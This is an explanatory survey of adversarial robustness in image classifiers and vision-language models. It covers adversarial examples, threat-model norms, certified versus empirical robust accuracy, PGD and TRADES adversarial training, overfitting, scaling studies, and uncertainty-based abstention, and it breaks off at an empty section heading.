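# Empirical and formal ways of making neural networks robust to small input changes

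## What it means for a network to be robust to small input changes

A neural network that classifies images is robust if small changes to an image leave the predicted class the same. Most networks are not robust. Someone with access to a network's weights can usually take a photograph that the network labels correctly and get a different label by shifting the pixel values by amounts too small to see. Researchers use empirical methods to make such changes harder to find or to flag inputs on which the prediction is unreliable, and they test these methods by attacking the finished network and counting the failures. They use formal methods to prove that no change below a stated size can alter the predicted class.

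An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a score (or logit) for each class and picks the class with the largest score. If a photograph scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and less for everything else, the classifier predicts "cat" with a margin of 0.5, the difference between the top two scores. The scores change continuously with the pixels, but the predicted class stays "cat" until the dog score overtakes the cat score, then switches abruptly to "dog". Robustness depends on how small a pixel change can eliminate the margin, and in most trained networks a very small change is enough.

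### How researchers found the problem

Two groups independently discovered around 2013 that small input changes can fool a classifier. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) approached the problem from computer security, where spammers and malware writers already edited their files to evade filters. The paper describes an attacker by a goal, a degree of knowledge about the classifier and a limit on how far the attacker may alter a sample. The attack starts from a malicious sample and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the "malicious" score fastest, stopping at the distance limit. On handwritten digits, it altered a 3 so that a linear classifier took it for a 7, though the image barely resembled a 7. The paper also tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. Removing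 a keyword would have corrupted the file, so the attacker could only add them, and five to ten additions got almost every file past a linear detector. An attacker who could not see inside the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and the labels that the real detector gave them.

Neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers in that experiment. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, the search continued and the networks failed too.

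Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a class of their choosing, while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximate optimiser. For every network and every image they tried, it found a change that worked, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. In one set of photographs, the network AlexNet labelled every original correctly and every slightly altered version "ostrich".

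Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero. Changes computed for one network can also cause errors in another. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the same dataset, computed adversarial changes for one, and enlarged them somewhat. The other network then misclassified 43% of the images, compared with 2.7% under random noise of equal size.

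Such tiny changes matter partly because a network can amplify the difference between two inputs. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest number L such that its outputs never differ by more than L times the distance between its inputs. Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on this constant of between 2.75 and 11 for each of AlexNet's eight main layers. Amplification multiplies from layer to layer, so together these bounds allow a factor of nearly 800,000. A sufficiently small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist, because the true constant may be far lower.

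*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are sensitive to small input changes because they are close to linear. In a weighted sum over thousands of pixels, tiny changes add up to a large one if each has the same sign as its pixel's weight. Random noise has the wrong sign for about half the pixels, so its effects mostly cancel out.

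Newer systems such as vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, have the same weakness. An attack in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) altered a picture of a military tank so that one such model described the tank as an ambulance.

### Which changes count as small

A claim of robustness means little until someone says which changes it covers. The threat model is the set of changes that a defense is meant to withstand. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, also assume that the attacker knows the network completely, and they choose the set so that the true label of the image should stay the same throughout it. Nearly always the set is "all changes up to size ε", and size needs a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers. Two norms dominate:

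- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

A change that moves three values by 3, 4 and 0 has ℓ2 length 5 and ℓ∞ length 4. The ε-ball of an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. For an input of two numbers, the ball is a disc in the ℓ2 norm and a square in the ℓ∞ norm.

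A classifier is ε-robust at an input x if it assigns the same class to every input in the ε-ball around x. This property is defined separately for each input, so a network can be ε-robust at one photograph but not at another.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, RobustBench uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Computers typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels. Croce and colleagues regard robustness to changes this small as necessary but not sufficient for a dependable classifier.

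Sizes in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms cannot be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three colour values for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. Work on Lipschitz networks often reports results for ℓ2 changes of length 36/255, about 0.14. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that length moves each value by 0.14/√3,072, or about 0.65/255, which is less than one brightness step. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, however, can move every value by eight steps. The ℓ2 length of that change is (8/255) × √3,072, or 1.74, about twelve times 36/255.

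It would be tempting to conclude that the ℓ∞ limit is simply the more generous one. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 may also spend all of it on one value and move that value by 36 steps, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Neither ball contains the other. For a change δ to an input of n values, the general relation is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

so a proof that covers ℓ2 changes up to 36/255 carries over to the ℓ∞ norm only up to 0.65/255. A network with 60% robust accuracy in one of these settings and a network with 60% in the other have passed different tests, and the two figures do not rank them.

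### Three accuracies

For a given network, test set and threat model, researchers want to know the true robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and at which it is ε-robust. Computing it requires determining, for each input, whether a counterexample exists anywhere in its ε-ball. This problem is NP-complete for the usual kinds of network, as *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, points out (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), and no known method for it stays fast as networks grow. In practice, researchers bound the true robust accuracy from above and below.

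An attack searches the ball around an input for a counterexample. Finding one proves that the network is not robust at that input, but a failed search does not prove robustness, because the attack may have been too weak to find a counterexample that exists. A network's empirical robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks.

A verifier tries to prove that the network scores the correct class above every other class throughout the ball. If the proof succeeds, the network is robust there. If it fails, either a counterexample exists or the verifier's estimates were too loose to rule one out. In principle, a complete verifier always determines whether a counterexample exists, given enough time. The network's certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves robustness.

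Every input with a valid proof is robust, so the certified figure cannot exceed the true one. Every robust input survives every attack, so the true figure cannot exceed the empirical one:

certified ≤ true ≤ empirical

Some methods give proofs that hold only with high probability, say 99.9%, so for those methods the left-hand inequality has the same small chance of being wrong.

Suppose we test a network on 100 images. It classifies 60 correctly, and a verifier proves it stable around each of them. It classifies another 15 correctly, but the verifier fails to prove it stable around them and an attack fails to change its answers. It misclassifies the remaining 25, either from the start or under attack. Certified robust accuracy is 60% and empirical robust accuracy is 75%. True robust accuracy is anywhere from 60% to 75%, depending on the 15 undecided images. With the same network, a better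 verifier might prove some of these robust, and a better attack might break some.

Real gaps can be much wider. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a small CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 changes of up to 32/255. The network classified 70.5% of the unchanged images correctly (its clean accuracy). It still classified 63.5% correctly under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated small steps up the slope of the network's error and pulls the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. Their new verifier proved 49% of the images robust. The best earlier verifier in the comparison proved 13.5%, and a crude bound from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants proved none.

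Much of the difference arises because older verifiers enclose an ℓ2 ball in a box. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so these verifiers have to rule out misclassification at many points that no attacker could reach. With those verifiers, one could say only that this network's true robust accuracy lay between 13.5% and 63.5%. A certified figure therefore depends on the proof method as well as on the network, and a low one may be due to a weakness in either.

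Terminology varies between papers, which matters when reading their results. For instance, *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses "empirical robust accuracy" for the lower bound from a verifier, the opposite of the more common usage above.

### Robust and certifiable, stable and correct

A network is certifiable if someone can compute, for a given input, a radius within which the predicted class provably stays the same, called a certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz networks, stresses that being certifiable does not imply being robust, or vice versa.

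A linear classifier can be easy to certify without being robust. If its score is w·x + b and the boundary between two classes is at zero, the ℓ2 distance from x to that boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. Certification therefore takes one line of arithmetic, but the distance may be tiny. Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear malware detector. Anyone with its weights could have calculated how many keywords to add to a malicious file for it to evade detection, and for almost every file the number was ten or fewer.

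The CIFAR-10 network with 63.5% accuracy under attack comes close to the opposite case. It may well be robust at most of the images it still classified correctly, but the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is 632, which is too large for the simple bound to give a useful certificate. Chiu and colleagues also tested a network with the same layers, trained to keep that product at 0.99. At the somewhat smaller radius of 24/255, the simple bound alone proved robustness for 39% of the images and their verifier for 54%, while 55.5% were still classified correctly under attack. This network's clean accuracy was lower, at 62%.

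A prediction can be stable without being correct, because the definition of ε-robustness does not refer to the true label. A classifier that outputs "cat" for every image is useless, but it is ε-robust at every input for every ε. Brau and colleagues note that when a network is confidently wrong about an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified robust accuracy counts only predictions that are both correct and certified. Measuring it requires true labels, which are available for test images but not for the images a network classifies in use.

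An attacker can exploit the gap between robustness and correctness. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that makes large but visually subtle changes to an image, outside the threat model, to try to move it deep inside the region of a wrong class. One certified classifier mislabelled such an image and issued a certificate of radius 0.24 for it, compared with 0.13 for the unaltered photograph. Both certificates were valid, since each guaranteed only that nearby images would get the same label. For unmanipulated inputs, the radius does carry some information about correctness, since misclassified images in the experiments in *RAT* (2025) tended to have smaller robust radii than correctly classified ones. This tendency doesn't guarantee that any particular image is classified correctly.

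### What each camp claims

Researchers on the empirical side think that strong attacks estimate a network's robustness better than certified lower bounds do. Croce and colleagues leave certified figures off their leaderboard because these bounds are often far below a network's true robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification, while good attacks usually come closer. These researchers favor training networks on attacked inputs (adversarial training) and testing them with the strongest attacks available. Related work estimates the uncertainty of each prediction so that a system can pass doubtful inputs to a person. None of these methods proves that a network is robust, but their defenders prefer a network that withstands every serious attack to a less robust one with a certificate.

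Proponents of formal methods respond that an attack tests only the changes it tries. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes the history of empirical defenses as a game of cat and mouse, in which each new defense holds until someone writes a better attack. A proof covers every attack within its threat model, including those nobody has invented yet. Researchers who build Lipschitz networks add that the proof can require little computation, because once a network has a known, small Lipschitz constant, the margin from a single ordinary run is enough to compute a certificate.

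## The case for training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely used defense against adversarial examples. During training, an attack keeps altering the images to raise the network's error, and the network learns from the altered images with their original labels. The finished network has the same layers as an ordinary one and takes the same time to classify an image.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, report that practitioners seem to prefer adversarial training to provable defenses. It gives higher accuracy under attack, works on very large networks without slowing them down in use, and works equally well for different threat models. Defending against another kind of change requires changing only the attack in the training code. By 2020, stronger attacks had defeated many other empirical defenses, but Wong, Rice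 and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, report that networks trained on strong attacks still held up.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on average. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when the network gives the true class y of an image x a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss anywhere in the ε-ball around it:

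min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, which finds the allowed change δ that gives the highest loss on an image. The outer part is training, which chooses the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses over all images, written E. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within ε. The statistician Abraham Wald studied problems of this form in the 1930s and 1940s.

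Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of images, the attack searches for harmful changes, and one ordinary training step then updates the weights using the changed images. This step treats the worst change as fixed, even though that change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions when the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

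### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The usual attack for the inner part is PGD. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε and a step size α, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random change δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. Move every value by α in the harmful direction.
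3. Cut any change larger than ε back to ε. This is the projection. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically seven to ten times during training and more often when testing.

As a formula, one round is

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

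Take a linear classifier with three inputs. Its score is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.6, and it answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The image x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.4) shows a cat and scores 0.3, so the classifier is right. The loss on this image is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which grows as the score falls. Let ε be 0.1 and α be 0.06, and suppose the random start is (0.05, −0.02, 0.07). To raise the loss, the attack lowers the first and third inputs, whose weights are positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative.

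| Round | Change δ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | (0.05, −0.02, 0.07) | 0.455 | 0.491 |
| 1 | (−0.01, 0.04, 0.01) | 0.245 | 0.578 |
| 2 | (−0.07, 0.10, −0.05) | 0.035 | 0.676 |
| 3 | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | −0.050 | 0.718 |

In round 3, the step alone would have produced (−0.13, 0.16, −0.11), and the projection cut all three values back to the limit. The classifier now labels the image "dog". Adversarial training would adjust the weights to lower the loss on this altered input. With a learning rate (the size of a weight update) of 0.1, the weights become about 2.03, −0.97 and 0.52, and the constant becomes −0.55. The altered image then scores 0.037 and is labeled "cat" again.

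### Why the search gives no guarantee

For a linear classifier, PGD finds the true worst case. The slope is the same everywhere, so the worst change moves every input by the full ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, here lowering the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35. In a deep network the slope varies across the ball, so the attack may stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a higher one.

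The loss from any change the attack finds is at most the maximum over the ball, so training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. Suppose the search returns a change with loss 0.4 but misses a corner of the ball where the loss is 3. Training reduces the first loss, but not necessarily the second. A guarantee would need an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which formal methods compute.

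To estimate how much the search misses, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images from CIFAR-10 and five from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The runs ended at many points far apart in the ball, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attack using only gradients would not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

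Their own measurements show that accuracy still falls when the attack uses more steps or restarts. The CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unchanged images correctly. Within the 8/255 limit, it kept 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under twenty steps. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the researchers used 100 steps and 20 restarts instead of 40 steps and one start. These losses are moderate, whereas the same kind of attack usually reduces an unprotected network's accuracy to about zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that verifiers have confirmed the robustness of small networks trained this way. The evidence that large networks are robust comes from attacks that failed.

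### Cheaper attacks and catastrophic overfitting

The main practical objection to adversarial training is that it is slow. Every attack step needs its own pass through the network, so an attack with N steps makes training about N times slower. The obvious way to speed it up is to take one step of the full size ε, an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). If the loss were linear across the ball, this single step would find the exact maximum. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM at the usual limit, the networks had no robustness to PGD.

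Wong and colleagues made single-step adversarial training work by starting the step from a random point in the ball of allowed perturbations. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, they trained a network in six minutes to 45% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues had needed about 80 hours to reach similar accuracy. Some of the time saved came from general techniques for fast training. With the same techniques, training on a multi-step attack took 69 minutes and reached a higher robust accuracy of 50.7%.

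Two small changes to the recipe each reduced accuracy under PGD to 0.00%. One was starting from zero instead of a random point, and the other was using a step of 16/255 instead of 10/255. Both networks still classified about 85% of unchanged images correctly, so the failure was visible only under a stronger test. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM run, the collapse came at about epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network had become resistant only to FGSM, the attack it was trained on.

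The collapse happened because the loss stopped being close to linear. In a comparison of the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby, the two stopped pointing in similar directions at the collapse. A single step follows the gradient at its starting point, so it then lands on an input that does not fool the network. The training loss stays low even though badly misclassified inputs lie elsewhere in the ball. Even one filter in a one-layer network can produce this effect.

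Their experiments also suggest that a random start helps by making the final change shorter on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate, and not through randomness itself. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy without randomness, compared with 45.6% with a random start. At larger limits the random start also failed, with zero robust accuracy at 10/255. In an experiment in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty when gradients within the ball point in different directions. It prevented the collapse at the larger limits too, but required extra computation.

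### TRADES

Standard adversarial training puts all its weight on attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated two ways in which a classifier can fail. It may misclassify the unchanged image, or it may classify that image correctly but have a decision boundary within ε of it. These cases don't overlap, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error

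Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in the ball of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's prediction for x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unchanged image. The second measures how far an attack can move the prediction from f(x), whether or not f(x) is correct. Implementations usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, as in the version given in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). The search again uses PGD, but it starts from a tiny random displacement because at x itself the two predictions are identical and the slope is zero.

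The weight 1/λ controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small standard network. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6%. A larger network at a weight of 6 reached 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same kind of twenty-step attack. Their method, TRADES, also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions.

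Robustness estimates for TRADES may be too high because, under certain settings, it produces networks whose gradients mislead attacks. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, cites *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) for this finding.

### Robust overfitting

Another doubt about TRADES came from a flaw in how researchers ran the older method. People usually train ordinary networks for as long as is practical, because accuracy on new images keeps improving or at least doesn't get much worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that doing the same in adversarial training makes networks less robust. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still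 falling. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at a limit of 4/255.

Robust overfitting is a slow decline that also affects training on strong multi-step attacks. The network gets better at resisting attacks on its training images, but that resistance carries over less and less to new images. In catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, the network loses its resistance to stronger attacks within a single epoch.

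Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting, including penalties on large weights and several ways of altering the training images. None clearly beat stopping early and keeping the best version of the network. Plain PGD training with early stopping also matched TRADES, which had a published accuracy under attack of 56.6% but fell to 49.4% when they trained it to the end. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from stopping at the right moment. Rice and colleagues chose the best version by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the peak figures, but hardly enough to explain a drop of eight points.

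Later methods have tried to keep networks from losing robustness late in training. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), BETA-AT, which gives the attack its own objective, did better than PGD training and TRADES in a comparison of the final networks. Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tried, only adding unlabelled images sometimes produced a more robust network than early stopping alone, though results varied widely from epoch to epoch. Adding more data turned out to be the most productive approach.

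### What data and compute buy

Robustness needs a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks on PGD attacks, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify unchanged images well. A simple boundary that separates two groups of points may still cut through the boxes of allowed changes around them, so a robust boundary has to be more complicated.

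Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far size and data can go. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, whose real training set has only 50,000. They then fitted the loss with a formula of the kind that researchers use for language models:

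L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters stand for fitted constants, and B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Increasing N shrinks the first term and increasing D shrinks the second, but E remains however large N and D become. With good generated images, the best use of extra compute was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

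According to the formula, earlier work had used compute inefficiently. The previous record network had 267 million weights and 70.69% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With the same amount of training compute, a network of 79 million weights trained with the new recipe reached 71.59%. With more compute and 300 million generated images, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. That run took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a very large number for images of 32 × 32 pixels.

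They forecast that with further scaling, robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That is roughly a billion times the compute of their best run, and they estimated it would take 25,000 H100 graphics chips about 3,000 years.

Part of the remaining gap may come from invalid test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the team's best network. Based on the combined answers, the researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had blurred the original object beyond recognition or made it resemble another class. If people would have classified all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked set would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau. With the invalid images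 removed, the network's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The human study was very small, and the 10³⁰ figure comes from extrapolating a curve across nine orders of magnitude, based on one family of networks and one dataset. The figure is best read as an argument against simply scaling up the same training. A better method could shift the whole curve, and an improvement that needed little extra compute appeared within months.

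*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) changed how the finished 73.71% network processes its internal features, without retraining any weights. The method computes each channel's average and spread over the training images, then replaces any feature close to its channel's average with the average itself. Such small deviations carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. Robust accuracy rose to 75.28%, with clean accuracy at 93.6%. The same change took the best ImageNet network from 59.56% to 62.12% at 4/255. These results may overstate the gain in robustness, because the replacement flattens the function in places and leaves gradient attacks without a slope to follow there. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

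*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 networks that RobustBench lists for this CIFAR-10 setting and found that the MeanSparse network was still the most robust. That network's clean accuracy was 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. None of the 98 dates from after 2024, so researchers may have run out of improvements or may have stopped submitting to the leaderboard.

Recent work on CIFAR-10 often aims to get better results from small networks. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small module that rescales a network's internal features, and trained it without generated data. The robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack rose from 44.3% to 47.3%. A twenty-step PGD attack, which is a weaker test, made the gain look three times as large, from 49.1% to 58.7%.

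### Robust vision-language models

The larger advances since 2024 concern models that connect images with text. The best-known one, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder that turn their inputs into lists of numbers. It trains on captioned web images, learning to give matching images and captions similar lists. It can then classify images into categories it never trained on. The user writes a sentence such as "This is a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP picks the sentence whose list is most similar to the image's. Attacks defeat it easily. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) reduced an ordinary CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to zero with attacks at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255.

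The first robust versions came from fine-tuning, a short round of additional training on attacked ImageNet photographs. Wang and colleagues instead used attacks while training the image encoder from scratch on about a billion web images. For each batch, the attack altered the images so that they seemed to match the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match them to the correct ones. To reduce computation, they began with small images and a two-step attack, then moved to larger images and up to four steps.

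Their model classified 74.8% of unchanged ImageNet photographs correctly and 60.0% under attacks limited to 4/255. The best fine-tuned models in the comparison scored 42.5% and 35.4% under attack. The new model also had a larger encoder and more training data, so the method explains only part of the difference. Still, 60.0% is close to the 62.12% that MeanSparse reached at the same limit with a network trained specifically on ImageNet classes. The two figures come from separate evaluations and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that adversarial training can produce a general-purpose model nearly as robust as a specialised one.

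Wang and colleagues then built their encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They trained it on images altered to make it predict the wrong next word. Its accuracy under attack was about 30 points higher than that of earlier robust models at describing images and about 20 points higher at answering questions. The same training failed completely with an ordinary CLIP encoder, so this second round of training seems to depend on an encoder that is already robust.

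Few groups can afford to train such a model from scratch, but fine-tuning has also improved. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, argue that earlier fine-tuning damaged CLIP because it trained the model to sort photographs into ImageNet classes instead of matching images to captions, its original task. They kept the original task and fine-tuned on a million attacked web images with their captions. Across 14 test datasets from varied fields, their model was more robust than earlier fine-tuned models and kept more of CLIP's general ability. The results improved steadily as they added more web data.

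## The case for measuring uncertainty and declining to answer

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the last section still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. With a reliable measure of uncertainty, a system could decline to classify those images and pass them to a person. Abstaining also helps with inputs that no ε-ball covers. For example, a classifier with ten classes assigns one of them to every photograph, even when the object in it belongs to none. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that a model 95% confident in a wrong class gives false assurance, while high uncertainty lets a person step in before anyone acts on the prediction.

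Rejecting uncertain inputs works well when there is no attacker. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of network on MNIST's handwritten digits and tested them on an even mix of digits and small pictures of clothing. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. Rejecting every clothing picture before any digit would score 87.5% on this measure, and rejecting at random would score 50%. All four scored about 84%.

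### Four sources of uncertainty estimates

An ordinary network turns its scores into a probability for each class, but those scores come from a single set of weights, and many other sets would fit the training data about as well. Their predictions tend to agree on familiar images and may disagree on unfamiliar ones, so most uncertainty methods compare predictions from several networks.

A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it on the training data D. The result, the posterior p(w | D), gives more probability to weights that explain the data better. The prediction is an average over all of them:

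p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws sets of weights whose distribution approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough, but it is practical only for networks of up to a few hundred thousand weights. Variational inference takes less computation and fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, often an independent bell curve for each weight, but it usually describes only the weights near one good solution.

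Monte Carlo dropout takes even less work. Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units of a network at each step. If the user leaves it on after training and runs the same image many times, the predictions vary, and their spread gives an estimate of uncertainty. The resulting versions of the network are all close to one solution, so the method tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

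Deep ensembles consist of several networks, typically five, trained separately from different random starting weights. The networks reach quite different solutions, which makes their disagreement more informative. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, but they require five times the computation of a single network.

Evidential models get an uncertainty estimate from a single run of a single network. For each class c, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence e_c. Adding 1 gives the parameters α_c = e_c + 1 of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class c is α_c/S, where S is the sum of all the α's. With three classes and no evidence, every α is 1, S is 3 and each class gets one third. With 40 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities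 are still one third each, but S is 123. S therefore distinguishes a lack of evidence from strong evidence that the image is ambiguous. The basic version can still be overconfident on inputs far from its training data.

### Splitting the uncertainty and setting a threshold

The usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, H = −Σ p_c log p_c. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for an even split. It separates into two parts:

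H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + I(y; w)

Data uncertainty (or aleatoric uncertainty) is the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is high when every network spreads its probability across several labels. Model uncertainty (or epistemic uncertainty) is the mutual information I between the label and the weights, and it is high when the networks' predictions differ. More training data can in principle reduce model uncertainty but not data uncertainty.

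Suppose an ensemble of two networks has to tell cats from dogs:

| Image | Probability of "cat" from each network | Total (bits) | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.55, 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Photograph of a fox | 0.95, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The total uncertainty is the same for the blurred photograph and the fox, but only the fox produces much disagreement among the networks. The split between data and model uncertainty isn't always this informative. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that mutual information can stay low even when the networks disagree, if each network's prediction is spread out. They also treat the split as a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind of uncertainty depending on the class of models.

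In selective prediction, a system answers if its uncertainty score u(x) ≤ τ and abstains otherwise. With total entropy as the score and τ = 0.5, the ensemble above answers "cat" for the clear photograph and passes the other two to a person. The share of inputs the system answers is its coverage, and the error rate on those answers is its selective risk. Abstaining lowers the error rate if errors tend to have higher uncertainty than correct answers. For example, if a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, and 15 of its 20 errors are among its 20 most uncertain predictions, abstaining on those 20 cuts its error rate from 20% to 5 in 80, or about 6%.

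### Errors in the early evidence

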